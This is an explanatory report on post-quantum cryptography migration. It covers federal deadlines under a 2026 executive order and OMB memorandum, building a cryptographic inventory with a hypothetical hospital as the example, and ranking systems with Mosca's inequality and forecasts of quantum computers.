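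Both Riou and Mattsson have a point. Large numbers of cheap devices can do a lot of damage, which is a good reason to build new ones with PQC but a weak reason for owners to scrap old ones by 2031. The final report formally makes the hardware problem worse, since the 2030 stage now applies to stronger keys too. In practice, the White House has since done most of the sorting Ericsson wanted, at least for federal systems.

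### The White House deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on June 22, 2026. The order directs OMB to require each agency to move its high value assets and high impact systems to PQC. These are the federal categories for information and systems whose loss would do the most harm. The deadline is December 31, 2030, for key establishment and December 31, 2031, for signatures. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST thinks these dates "leave little margin."

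Under the order, a high value asset may still sign with RSA throughout 2031, although NIST will already have deprecated RSA. An agency that does this would have to formally accept the risk for some of its most sensitive systems. It would be simpler to finish migrating signatures by the end of 2030 too.

OMB carried out its part two days later in memorandum M-26-15. It extended both deadlines to other systems that hold highly sensitive data or that an agency judges especially exposed, and it laid out the work in five phases:

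1. **2026–2027:** strategy, planning and discovery, including the inventory
2. **2027–2028:** pilots and early migration of priority systems
3. **2028–2030:** key establishment on all priority systems
4. **2031:** signatures on all priority systems
5. **2035:** everything else, depending on risk and on what vendors sell

OMB wrote this schedule for a quantum computer that might arrive in the coming decade, and it fits December's call for speed badly. An agency could follow the phases faithfully and have little more than pilots running by the start of 2028. It could also move faster without breaking any rule, because the White House separately tells agencies in the memorandum to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. The phases say nothing about 2032 to 2034, when most ordinary systems would presumably have to move. (There is also a slip in the appendix, which asks agencies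 for milestones for "all three migration phases.")

Agencies must support TLS 1.3, the current version, by January 2, 2030, ahead of the main deadlines. OMB calls TLS 1.3 foundational for PQC on networks, so an agency still running TLS 1.2 has to finish that upgrade first.

Agencies had 120 days, until October 22, 2026, to send OMB their migration plans. The plans had to follow IR 8547, but NIST did not publish the final version until October 27. An agency that met the deadline and relied on the published draft may have planned on full approval for P-256 until the end of 2035. It now has reason to revisit that part of its plan, and OMB expects agencies to keep revising.

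### Who has to meet which date

The nearest date in NSA's CNSA 2.0, January 1, 2027, applies only to new purchases for national security systems. For equipment already in service, NSA's December advisory lists algorithms for operators to look for, but those algorithms are not necessarily insecure. As Garrett notes in *What do we do with keys?* (2026), NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family.

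| Organization or system | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' high value assets and high impact systems | EO 14412 and M-26-15 | Key establishment by December 31, 2030; signatures by December 31, 2031 |
| Other systems that agencies must prioritize | M-26-15 | The same two dates |
| Agencies' remaining systems | M-26-15 and IR 8547 | Migration by 2035; older algorithms deprecated after 2030 |
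| National security systems | CNSA 2.0 | New purchases from January 1, 2027 |
| Federal contractors | A purchasing rule that the order calls for | December 31, 2030, if the rule becomes final |
| Other private firms | No general federal deadline | IR 8547's dates, for planning |

The contractors' row is the least certain. The order gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules until December 19 to publish a proposed rule, which would not yet be binding. The rule would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's FIPS, including those that contain post-quantum algorithms, by the end of 2030. The order does not define "covered contractors."

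It is also unclear how much such a rule would require. It has no separate date for signatures, so contractors might have to sign with PQC a year before the agencies they work for. But the older signature standard, FIPS 186-5, is also a FIPS, so a contractor could argue that RSA signatures still comply unless NIST withdraws that standard or the council words the rule carefully. Contractors should check the proposal for both points when it appears.

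Firms that sell nothing to the government have more freedom, as Pogorelec notes in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), but suppliers or other governments will set the timetable for many of them. Coker reports that Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft have set a 2029 deadline for full migration. Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems. A company that operates in several of these countries would probably do best to plan around the earliest date that applies to it.

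### The order's near deadlines

Several of the order's tasks are due a set number of days after June 22. The 180-day tasks are due on Saturday, December 19, 2026, and the 270-day tasks on March 19, 2027.

| Due | Task | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2026 | Each agency names a PQC migration lead | Names go to the White House, with no duty to publish |
| September 20, 2026 | OMB issues guidance to agencies | Met on June 24 |
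| October 22, 2026 | Agencies submit migration plans (set by M-26-15) | Plans go to the White House, with no duty to publish |
| December 19, 2026 | NIST starts a pilot migration on some of its own systems | Not yet due |
| December 19, 2026 | NIST revises its validation program to work faster | Not yet due |
| December 19, 2026 | Purchasing council proposes the contractor rule | Not yet due |
| December 19, 2026 | NSA sends the president its first annual progress report | Not yet due |
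| March 19, 2027 | CISA publishes minimum elements for a cryptographic bill of materials | Not yet due |
| March 19, 2027 | Purchasing council proposes a rule on reporting contractors' cryptographic flaws | Not yet due |

OMB's guidance is the only one of these tasks that outsiders can easily confirm is complete, and it came almost three months early. NIST has until the end of 2027 to finish its pilot, so agencies will already be in their own pilot phase when the full results arrive.

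A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) is a machine-readable list of the algorithms, libraries and protocols inside a product. The March guidance should make these lists consistent enough for software to check them automatically. Until then, a buyer may get a different kind of document from each vendor. This inconvenience is a poor reason to delay an inventory, which OMB expects agencies to be working on now.

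On October 6, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ready 24 large agencies were. According to EconoTimes, none had fully addressed the three preparatory practices that the auditors reviewed. The gaps included cryptographic expertise, inventories, funding and plans for testing. The migration plans due 16 days later had to cover inventory methods, funding and staff, so some agencies were probably describing work they had barely begun.

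### Whether the December statements moved a date

No legal deadline has changed. The dates in the executive order stand until the president changes them. NIST's December 3 statement is only advice, and NSA has not changed its January 1 purchasing date.

NIST could change its own dates without a new order. OMB's instruction to follow IR 8547 also covers any "successor document," so a replacement would apply to agencies' plans as soon as NIST published it. NIST could also retire an algorithm before the order's deadlines. If it disallowed 256-bit curves after 2028, agencies would have to stop relying on them everywhere two years before the order requires PQC on even their most important systems. But an earlier date would probably remain guidance until NIST finished revising SP 800-131A or issued some other binding rule.

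In the 2024 thread, Mike Ounsworth told NIST that the draft gave it no way to bring the dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. He also questioned sorting algorithms by bits of security, because a mathematical advance could weaken every RSA key at once and leave people unsure which row of the table applied to them. An undisclosed attack on algorithms now in use creates the same difficulty. Treating all key sizes alike, as Ivezic says the final report does, avoids that confusion, but the dates are still based on forecasts that NIST now considers out of date.

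## Making an inventory of cryptography

A cryptographic inventory records which cryptography an organization uses, where it runs and what it protects. NIST explains in its FAQ that the inventory comes first because an organization cannot effectively prioritize or migrate cryptography it has not identified.

OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), written for Congress, also warns that one old machine that cannot run PQC may delay the migration of every system that connects to it. Two systems can connect only if they support the same algorithms, and many will send nothing if they cannot establish a secure connection. OMB wants agencies to find these old machines as early as possible, because replacing them is slow and expensive.

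The December warning makes an inventory even more useful. If the agencies name the affected algorithms, an organization that already knows which of its systems use the curve P-256, for example, can act the same day instead of first having to search for them.

### What a record contains

A hypothetical hospital group has five systems. Patients use a portal to read test results and write to their doctors. Every night an outside company collects a copy of the patient records for a backup archive, which keeps them for 25 years. The wards have infusion pumps that should last 12 years and that check a signature before installing new firmware. Staff log in to computers with smart cards, and a public website gives visiting hours and directions.

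The record for the archive link might look like this. Its fields mostly follow the list in NIST's FAQ.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Nightly transfer of patient records to the backup archive |
| Owners | Head of medical records; leader of the network team |
| Protocol | TLS 1.2 |
| Algorithms and parameters | Key establishment: elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman on P-256. Server's signature: RSA, 2,048 bits. Data: AES-256 in GCM mode |
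| Keys | One RSA private key, which the network team looks after; expires with its certificate |
| Certificate | From the hospital's own certificate authority; expires June 2027; the chain ends at an RSA root |
| Library | OpenSSL 3.0; FIPS 140 validation not yet checked |
| Hardware root of trust | None; the private key is in a file on the gateway server |
| Data and lifetime | Full patient records, confidential for 25 years (until 2051 for a copy sent in 2026) |
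| Ease of replacement | Algorithms are set in a configuration file, but ML-KEM needs TLS 1.3 and OpenSSL 3.5 or later, and both ends must change |
| Vendor boundary | The archive company runs the receiving end; its library is unknown |
| Evidence | Gateway logs and a network scan, November 2026. High confidence for the hospital's end, low for the company's |

The record should include details about the key, but not the key itself. It should also list AES, even though AES doesn't need to be replaced, because the record should show everything that protects the data. How easily a system's cryptography can be replaced depends partly on whether the system has room for the new algorithms' larger keys and signatures, which matters most on small devices.

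A careful inventory records parameters, such as the specific curve, because NSA's December list covers only some elliptic curves. A record that just says "elliptic curve" is too vague to check against that list.

The evidence row is an addition to NIST's list, taken from *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability* (Zelenovic, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a case study of a large European company that handles mail, payments and digital identity. The company graded the evidence behind each record as high, medium or low. Of the 12 sample records in the study, it rated six high and three low. The three low records covered an old mainframe, a fleet of connected devices in sorting centers, and a payroll service run entirely by a supplier. Most organizations should expect trouble in the same places.

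In short form, the hospital's five records look like this:

| System | Algorithms to replace | What they protect, and for how long | Weakest part of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient portal | P-256 key establishment, elliptic-curve certificate, RSA-signed login tokens | Test results and messages, private for decades | Code from the portal's supplier |
| Archive link | P-256 key establishment, RSA-2048 certificate | Full patient records, 25 years | The archive company's end |
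| Infusion pumps | RSA-2048 firmware signatures | The pumps' software, 12 years | Whether anyone can change the key that checks the signatures |
| Staff smart cards | RSA-2048 keys on the cards | Logins, until the card expires after three years | Older applications that accept the cards |
| Public website | Elliptic-curve certificate | Public information, nothing secret | Settings that the hosting company controls |

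An inventory can identify finished work as well as problems. The website's key establishment is not in the second column because the hosting company has already enabled a hybrid with ML-KEM.

The inventory would also help an attacker, so the hospital should restrict who can read it. Memorandum M-23-02, *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Young, 2022), set the first federal inventory rules. It required agencies to submit code numbers for their systems and leave out any name that revealed a system's function or location.

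### What logs show and miss

NIST's FAQ is at its most practical on logs, which many organizations already collect in one place for security monitoring. It describes five sources.

| Log source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key management | Which applications use which keys, how often, and each key's type | Keys kept outside the cloud service |
| Networks, proxies and load balancers | TLS versions, cipher suites and certificates on live connections | Traffic that does not pass the logging equipment |
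| Operating systems | Which programs read private keys or load cryptographic libraries | Often, which algorithm the program then uses |
| Identity providers | Signature algorithms on login tokens | Applications with their own login |
| Certificate authority | Each certificate request, with requester, key length and signature algorithm | Certificates from outside authorities and self-signed ones |

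At the hospital, the load balancer covers much of the portal, and the certificate authority's log covers the smart cards. The pumps may not appear in any of the five sources, since they check a signature only when someone installs firmware and probably keep no central log of those checks.

Network logs need some decoding. One of NIST's examples is the cipher suite ECDHE-RSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256. "ECDHE" means that the two sides established a key with elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, and "RSA" means that the server proved its identity with RSA. Both are quantum-vulnerable. The rest of the name describes symmetric encryption and hashing, which can stay in use. The name does not include the curve used for the connection.

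TLS 1.3 makes this harder because its cipher suites specify only the symmetric cipher and the hash. Two connections can show the same suite even if one uses P-256 alone and the other uses a hybrid with ML-KEM. To tell them apart, the hospital must also log the "group", the field that identifies the key-establishment method. TLS 1.3 also encrypts the server's certificate, so a sensor that passively monitors traffic can't read it. An organization that upgrades to TLS 1.3 to prepare for PQC may therefore get less information from its old logging rules.

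The FAQ describes these logs as "already flowing", which is optimistic for the operating-system sources. Windows leaves its detailed certificate log off by default, Sysmon has to be installed separately, and on Linux someone has to write rules to watch the key folders.

The bigger limitation is that logs record only what ran while logging was on. They miss a program that runs once a year, a backup key that nobody has used since the last disaster drill, and an old algorithm that a server still accepts but no client has recently requested. The last of these matters for federal agencies because Young's memorandum counts cryptography as "actively used" if the system could use it in operation, even if only for an old client, and logs alone can't establish that.

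### What scanners find

An active network scanner fills part of this gap. Tools such as sslscan, a free scanner on NIST's list, connect to a server repeatedly, offer it different cipher suites and note which it accepts. A scan can therefore find suites that the server allows but that don't appear in logs because no connection has used them. The free service crt.sh searches public certificate records by domain name, so it can find certificates that a department bought without telling anyone. Neither method detects a file encrypted on a disk or a signature check inside a pump.

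Scanning can also disrupt fragile equipment. For this reason, the company that Zelenovic and colleagues studied scanned in stages, starting with its most valuable systems and scanning only during the limited hours when it could risk a fault. A hospital should test a scanner on a spare pump before scanning equipment in use on a ward.

Finding cryptography inside software requires tools that read source code or compiled programs. The simplest tools search for text. The scanner in *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing* (2026) starts with 15 classes of text pattern, for names such as RSA and X25519, and assigns a confidence of only 0.5 to findings based on a pattern alone. More careful tools parse the code to find actual calls to cryptographic functions.

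Näther and Hirsch (2026), in *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, built a cryptography scanner called Crypsy and ran it on test files containing 197 known uses of cryptography. It found 130 of them, or 66%. Of the 67 misses, 43 came from differences in counting, mostly because Crypsy recorded an encryption object once where the answer key listed every call to it. Without those 43, the detection rate was 84%.

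Näther and Hirsch also compared Crypsy with CBOMkit, part of a toolset that NIST's FAQ links to, on 70 uses of cryptography in the Go programming language. Crypsy found 62 and CBOMkit found 38. Of the 55 uses involving functions that CBOMkit's documentation says it covers, Crypsy found 50 and CBOMkit found 36. Näther and Hirsch wrote both Crypsy and the test, which probably favors Crypsy. Still, CBOMkit is widely available and missed about a third of what it is supposed to cover, which suggests that relying on a single scanner is risky.

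Crypsy scanned 57,610 files across ten real services in under six minutes and found 370 cryptographic items. It found everything on the researchers' hand-compiled list, although they note that their list was incomplete. Only 52 of the 370 items were candidates for migration to PQC, and 43 were in test files, so someone has to sort through such results before using them for planning.

Crypsy can identify an algorithm when a programmer has written its name into the call, but not when the program determines it at run time. The White House tells agencies to put the choice of algorithm in configuration files so that they can change it without new software. This makes programs easier to migrate, but their source code alone may reveal less about which algorithms they use. A scan therefore needs to include the configuration files, though there may be no tool that can read old or vendor-specific formats.

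### Bills of materials

When the hospital buys software, it usually gets no source code to scan. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) is meant to fill that gap, since the vendor has the code and can produce the CBOM while building the software.

The White House also uses the term for a larger inventory. It wants each agency to have a central CBOM that combines results from code tests, network scanners and analysis of software bills of materials (SBOMs), the more established lists of a product's software components. If an SBOM includes OpenSSL 3.0, for instance, the agency knows that the product contains code for RSA and elliptic curves.

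Software bills of materials (SBOMs) are an unreliable basis for a cryptographic inventory. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared tools that generate them and found that two of the better ones agreed on only 32.83% of packages in Python software. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes part of the problem to ambiguous specifications. If a tool leaves out a package, any cryptography in that package will also be missing from the inventory.

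Even an accurate CBOM describes only the product as shipped, not which algorithms the hospital has switched on, what data they protect or who owns the system. Näther and Hirsch note that CycloneDX, the common CBOM format, defines how to record cryptographic items but not how to find them. The hospital can question the pump maker without waiting for CISA's March guidance on CBOMs. For example, it can ask which algorithm checks the firmware and whether an update can change it.

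### What federal agencies have learned

Federal agencies have had to submit inventories every year since May 2023. Young's memorandum listed nine items to report for each system, including its sensitivity, its algorithms and key lengths, its operating system, where it is hosted and how long its data needs protection. It limited the first rounds to high value assets, high impact systems and other systems at particular risk.

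CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) found that automated tools might collect only three of the nine items: the algorithm details, the type and vendor of the software, and the operating system. It was uncertain whether tools could collect even the algorithm details from anything other than digital certificates, which state their algorithms openly. CISA warned that tools might not detect cryptography embedded in software packages or custom applications, so agencies might have to ask vendors about it and track it by hand.

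Discovery tools have improved since August 2024, but better scanning will not supply all of the other six items. No scanner can detect from a network connection that the records sent over it are ones the hospital must keep secret for 25 years. Someone in the records department has to provide that information, and the hospital will need it most when deciding which system to move first.

In 2024, OMB still required an annual manual inventory, in which staff researched each piece of hardware and software. By June 2026, it considered manual methods "often insufficient" and wanted agencies to automate where feasible. It is also reasonable for private organizations to use tools to search broadly and people to collect the facts that tools can't detect.

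In 2024, the Office of the National Cyber Director used the inventories and agencies' estimates to project that migrating the priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. OMB called this figure rough and highly uncertain. A significant part of it was for replacing systems that cannot accept new algorithms, for example because the old ones are built into the hardware. If the inventories missed many such systems, the real cost will be higher.

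Agencies probably missed some systems in their inventories. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), the October audit of 24 agencies, attributes their incomplete preparation partly to a lack of processes for building inventories. The White House had written in June that agencies' inventories had "already identified" the legacy systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. Timing may explain part of this discrepancy, because GAO's public report is a version of a restricted one from September 2025, and agencies may have improved since. Smaller agencies are furthest behind because they often lack the staff, money and expertise, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*.

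Federal inventories have been incomplete for three years, which is a good reason not to wait for a complete one before acting. The hospital knows enough about its archive link to start work on it now, while it is still inventorying its pumps.

### How a bad inventory reveals itself

The easiest way to test the inventory is to compare it with lists the organization already has. *Mappings of Migration to PQC Project Capabilities to NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025) describes matching the output of discovery tools to existing inventories of hardware, software and services. If the hospital's certificate authority lists 4,100 valid certificates and the inventory has 2,600, the other 1,500 are on machines that nobody has recorded. If the equipment register lists 900 pumps and the inventory has none, the scan did not reach the wards.

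Comparing the results of two discovery methods also gives an estimate of how many systems both have missed. Suppose the logs show 80 systems that use public-key cryptography, a network scan shows 60, and 40 are on both lists. The scan found half of the systems in the logs, so it probably found about half of all systems, which puts the total near 120. The two lists together contain 100 systems, so about 20 are still missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because the estimate assumes that the two methods miss different things, and both can easily miss the same device, such as a pump.

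An inventory with no unknowns is suspicious, given that a quarter of the sample records in Zelenovic and colleagues' study rested on weak evidence. An inventory is also suspicious if every entry came from the same tool or if the owner is always "IT". Entries older than the last round of equipment purchases are probably wrong, since new devices and software updates can change the cryptography in use.

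A short drill will expose most of these faults. Someone picks an algorithm, say P-256 for key establishment, and asks for a list of every system that uses it, with each system's owner and the data at stake. The hospital's staff should be able to identify the portal and the archive link within an hour. If they need a new scan to answer, they should fix the inventory before an agency names an algorithm in a real warning.

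## Deciding which systems to move first

No organization can replace all its public-key cryptography at once, so it has to choose an order. Connections that carry long-lived secrets usually come first. Devices that will stay in service for many years and signature checks that nobody can change also need early attention. Official guidance mostly supports this order, but it assumes that the attacker needs a quantum computer, which the December warning gives some reason to doubt.

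### The official criteria

NIST's December 3 statement does not specify which systems are "high-risk and critical", but White House memorandum M-26-15 requires federal agencies to prioritize high impact systems, high value assets, and any other system that holds highly sensitive data or seems particularly vulnerable to a quantum attack.

A system counts as high impact if the loss of any one of its confidentiality, integrity or availability could do a high degree of harm. If the hospital group in the inventory example belonged to a federal agency, its infusion pumps would probably qualify on integrity alone, even though they hold few secrets worth recording.

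The memorandum says that agencies "should" (not "must") include two more kinds of system. The first is any system with data that will still be sensitive in 2030. This test is easy to apply but coarse, since it treats a bid that stays secret until 2031 the same as a patient record that stays secret until 2051. The second is any system that uses quantum-vulnerable algorithms to control who can log in. This fits slightly awkwardly with the memorandum's schedule, because logins often depend on signatures, which agencies may leave until 2031. The hospital's smart cards, for example, would be a priority but would have the later of the two deadlines.

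Agencies must also identify systems that cannot support PQC, even in a hybrid, and give them priority for replacement or retirement. Because such replacements are slow, this rule makes most sense as advice about what to start first, not what to finish first. Read literally, it would also give high priority to an obsolete server that holds no sensitive data, which can't be the intention.

NIST's final transition report takes a similar approach. According to Coker, it gives priority to ML-KEM for data that is particularly sensitive or must stay secret for a long time. Pogorelec reports that lower-risk applications may move later.

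### What the FAQ and CSWP 48 add

NIST's FAQ answers the question of where to start a migration with six links and no text. The most useful for setting priorities is probably the *PQC Migration Handbook*, now in its second edition, by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and two research institutes. *PMMP* (2023), a paper on managing the migration, describes the handbook's formula for urgency, which combines how long an organization's assets must stay secure, how long it needs to migrate, and how long until a large quantum computer exists. The other links include a roadmap from a coalition led by the nonprofit MITRE, a maturity model and a checklist.

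The FAQ's bluntest advice on what to move first is the title of an article by IBM's Michael Osborne, "Start with TLS and ignore almost everything else for now". The FAQ cites it in a later phase, under a question about TLS. That advice would suit the hospital's portal and archive link, but not its pumps.

CSWP 48 is for organizations that already manage security risks with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or its catalog of controls, SP 800-53. In it, Newhouse and colleagues map tools for the migration to items in those two documents. For example, they map tools that search an inventory for weak algorithms to the framework's item ID.RA-05, which covers using threats, vulnerabilities, likelihoods and impacts to decide which risks to deal with first. The hospital could enter "archive link uses P-256" in the same risk register as its unpatched servers and score both on the same scales. Newhouse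 and colleagues also suggest using the mappings to show senior managers that money spent on an inventory helps meet other security requirements.

The paper doesn't rank systems, and its mappings describe laboratory demonstrations, so they don't cover many of the framework's operational goals. It also appears to still be a draft. NIST (2025) released it in September 2025 and took comments until October 20, and in August 2026 the NCCoE project page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The FAQ lists it as published and doesn't mention the review.

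### Mosca's inequality

Much of the advice on timing goes back to a test by the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Let *X* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *Y* the years the organization needs to migrate, and *Z* the years until someone has a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). The organization has a problem if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

Suppose the hospital needs three years to migrate its archive link, whose records must stay secret for 25 years. A record sent under the old algorithm on the last day before the switch must stay secret until 28 years from now. If someone records that transfer and gets a CRQC 20 years from now, the record will have stayed secret for only 17 of the required 25 years.

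By the same inequality, the migration has to finish within *Z* − *X* years. If a CRQC is 15 years away and the hospital's records need 25 years of secrecy, *Z* − *X* is −10, so the hospital should have finished ten years ago. Migrating late still limits the damage, because each month of delay gives an eavesdropper another month of records.

*Post-Quantum Security* (2024), a survey, points out that an organization can try to shorten its migration time, *Y*, until the inequality no longer holds. *Y* is almost the only term it controls. Deleting its records sooner wouldn't delete the copy an eavesdropper has already made.

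Signatures don't keep anything secret, so they need a different *X*. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a method for ranking an organization's network services, therefore calculates two margins for each service. The confidentiality margin is Mosca's. The authentication margin replaces the secrecy period with how long an identity, a signed file or a built-in key must remain trustworthy. For a pump that checks its firmware with a fixed RSA key, that is the pump's 12 years in service.

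### Estimates of when a CRQC will exist

The FAQ's three ranges for *Z* are by 2030, in 15 to 20 years, and in 30 years or more. They leave out 2031 to 2040, although several recent estimates fall in or near that period. The White House wrote in June that a CRQC may arrive "in the coming decade". Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that one could appear within five years. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Aaronson Warns* that, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, hardware experts now expect one around 2029.

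Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* that the odds of RSA being breakable will pass 50% between 2030 and 2032. The estimate deserves only modest weight because it depends on assumed rates of progress in hardware and software, and all of the researchers have ties to EnQuanta, which develops post-quantum products. Still, estimates have clearly moved earlier since 2023, when *PMMP* gave the prevailing expert assumption as 2040 to 2050.

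Some estimates concern the size of the machine instead of the date. In *Alice & Bob*, Ivezic (2026) reports a calculation by the quantum computing company Alice & Bob that 22,593 "cat qubits", which are designed to suppress one of the two main types of error, could break RSA-2048 in three days. Nobody has built such a machine, but the calculation suggests that an early CRQC would break only about 120 RSA keys a year.

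*GAUGE* (2026), a mathematical framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats the timing of a migration as a decision under uncertainty. The best policy is to move once the probability of a CRQC passes a threshold, rather than on a fixed date. Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the CRQC's arrival date is certain. Any published deadline therefore depends on a guess about probabilities, even if its author never states one. For instance, if the hospital kept its archive link on P-256 until NIST's 2035 cutoff, the last records it sent that way would have to stay secret until the end of 2060, so it would be betting that nobody builds a CRQC in the next 34 years.

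### The hospital's five systems

The table applies the inequality to the hospital, counting from December 2026. The migration times are rough guesses for illustration, and the ten-year column fills the gap in the FAQ's ranges. "Late" means *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z* by the number of years shown.

| System | *X*: secrecy or service life | *Y*: migration | *X* + *Y* | CRQC by 2030 (4 years) | In 10 years | In 15 to 20 years | In 30 years |
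|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive link | 25 | 3 | 28 | 24 late | 18 late | 8 to 13 late | 2 to spare |
| Patient portal | 25 | 2 | 27 | 23 late | 17 late | 7 to 12 late | 3 to spare |
| Infusion pumps | 12 | 4 | 16 | 12 late | 6 late | 1 late to 4 to spare | 14 to spare |
| Staff smart cards | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 late | 2 to spare | 7 to 12 to spare | 22 to spare |
| Public website | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 to spare | 8 to spare | 13 to 18 to spare | 28 to spare |

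For the archive link and the portal, *X* is how long the data must stay secret, and for the pumps and cards, it is how long they stay in service. The website's content is public and its certificate can be replaced within months, so its *X* is roughly zero.

The systems rank in the same order in every column because the calculation subtracts the same *Z* from every total. The forecast does affect how many systems are late: four if a CRQC arrives by 2030, three if it takes ten years, two or three if it takes 15 to 20, and none if it takes 30. Disagreement about the date therefore matters a lot for the size of next year's budget but very little for which system to move first. The archive link and the portal rank highest in every column, and the one-year difference between them is too small to be meaningful when the inputs are guesses.

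The forecast of when a CRQC will arrive matters most for the pumps. The hospital expects to keep buying pumps with RSA firmware checks for four more years and will retire the last of them in 2042. If a CRQC arrives in 2041, the last pumps will be vulnerable for a year, which the hospital can avoid by ending these purchases a year earlier, at the end of 2029. If a CRQC arrives in 2030, pumps already on the wards will be vulnerable for years, and the hospital may have to isolate or replace them early.

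The hospital can cancel a smart card before it expires, so the three-year card life need not be added to the migration time. If a CRQC arrives in 2030, the five-year migration alone would still finish a year too late.

Years of lateness don't measure how much harm an attack would do. Forged pump firmware could kill a patient, whereas a leaked test result usually can't. A ranking that considers both lateness and harm can change with the forecast. If the hospital expected a CRQC in 2030, it could reasonably put the pumps ahead of the portal. If it expected one in 20 years, the portal would come first, because every pump it is about to buy would have been retired by then.

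*Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* allows for this with an urgency score that runs from 0 to 5 and stops rising once a service is five years late. If a CRQC arrived in 2030, the archive link, the portal and the pumps would all score 5 and the cards 4.5, so other factors would decide the order of the first three. Very long-lived services may keep the same score in every scenario.

Another approach is to estimate what each month of delay costs. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) lists the risks from ordinary attacks and from later decryption together, measuring both in money per unit of time. These estimates help when one team has to decide which of two jobs to do first. Suppose each month of delay costs three units for the archive link and one for the portal, and the team needs eight months to move the link and four to move the portal. The total cost of delay is 3 × 8 + 1 × 12 = 36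 units if the team moves the archive link first, and 1 × 4 + 3 × 12 = 40 if it moves the portal first. The archive link should therefore go first, although it takes twice as long.

The money figures are uncertain. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* cites a comparison by Baradziej of four families of models. Their recommendations conflicted because the models differed in how they represented the arrival of a CRQC, what discount rate they used, and whether they counted the harm when someone intercepts data or only later. For example, a leak that will cost $10 million in 15 years is worth about $3.6 million today at a discount rate of 7%, and $6.4 million at 3%. A model that counts the harm on the day of interception uses the full $10 million. A hospital that hires a consultant to rank its systems should ask which of these choices the consultant made.

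### Why key establishment usually comes before signatures

"Harvest now, decrypt later" attacks threaten encrypted traffic but not authentication. In the 2024 draft of the transition report, Moody and colleagues therefore let organizations keep using quantum-vulnerable signatures for authentication until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer is available, but require them to disable those signatures then. Modern protocols such as TLS use separate keys for key establishment and authentication, so an organization can replace one algorithm before the other.

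Key establishment is also usually easier to change than signatures. For many connections, updating the software at both ends is enough. New signatures may also require changes to certificate authorities and new hardware, such as smart cards. Grover and colleagues call TLS the easiest part of an organization's systems to migrate, because its keys are temporary and the two ends negotiate their algorithms. They expect more trouble with code and firmware signing, where keys can last for more than a decade and devices may lack room for larger signatures.

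This difficulty is a good reason to finish signatures later, but also to start them early. If the smart cards need five years and the hospital adopts the federal deadline of December 31, 2031, it has to start work on them this month. "Key establishment first" works best as a rule about which job to finish first. An organization that finishes key establishment before starting on signatures will probably miss the deadline for signatures.

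Long-lived devices are the main exception to the usual order. Moody and colleagues note that manufacturers sometimes cannot update the code that checks signatures after a device leaves the factory. If such a device might still be in use when a CRQC exists, it should require quantum-resistant signatures from the start. A hospital that buys pumps in 2027 therefore can't change its choice of signatures until 2039, whatever the federal schedule allows.

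Even where the manufacturer can change the key, it must do so before attackers can forge signatures made with the old one. The IETF draft *PQC use cases* (2024) notes that some devices stay active for decades and that firmware updates also deliver new trust anchors, or root keys. The manufacturer has to sign the update containing the new key with the old key, so an attacker who can forge that signature can install their own key the same way.

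The hospital's inventory doesn't yet show whether anyone can change the key in its pumps. The maker's answer could change the pumps' place in the table more than any new forecast of quantum hardware. If the maker can change the key, the 12-year service life no longer counts, and the total falls from 16 years to perhaps two, the time needed to update every pump. The pumps would then join the website at the bottom of the table. If the maker can't, the total stays at 16 years, and only replacing the pumps will help.

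Signed documents can be another exception. A consent form may have to stand up in court for 25 years, and a forger in 2040 could produce one dated 2026 with a valid-looking signature. The hospital can protect genuine forms by adding a post-quantum signature and a trusted timestamp before forgery becomes possible. This job is easy to overlook because people rarely think of a filing system as a device with a long service life.

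### If the attack does not need a quantum computer

Matishak and Martin quote the three agencies as describing the December discoveries as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". That wording fits an attack that runs on ordinary computers but doesn't establish that one exists, so what follows is conditional.

If such an attack exists and a well-funded government can afford to run it, *Z* is zero for the affected algorithm. Every system that uses the algorithm is already late, so the inequality no longer separates urgent systems from the rest. The grace period for authentication is also over. The White House's one-year gap between key establishment and signatures would still give agencies more time for the harder job, but they could no longer assume that signatures were safe in the meantime.

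The effect on the hospital would depend on the algorithm.

| System | If only P-256 is weak | If RSA-2048 is weak too |
|---|---|---|
| Archive link | Attacker can read recorded transfers | Attacker can also pose as the hospital's server |
| Patient portal | Attacker can read recorded traffic and pose as the portal | Attacker can also forge login tokens |
| Infusion pumps | No direct effect | Attacker can forge firmware |
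| Staff smart cards | No direct effect | Attacker can log in as staff |
| Public website | Attacker can pose as the website | Little further effect |

(The table assumes that the portal's and the website's certificates use P-256.)

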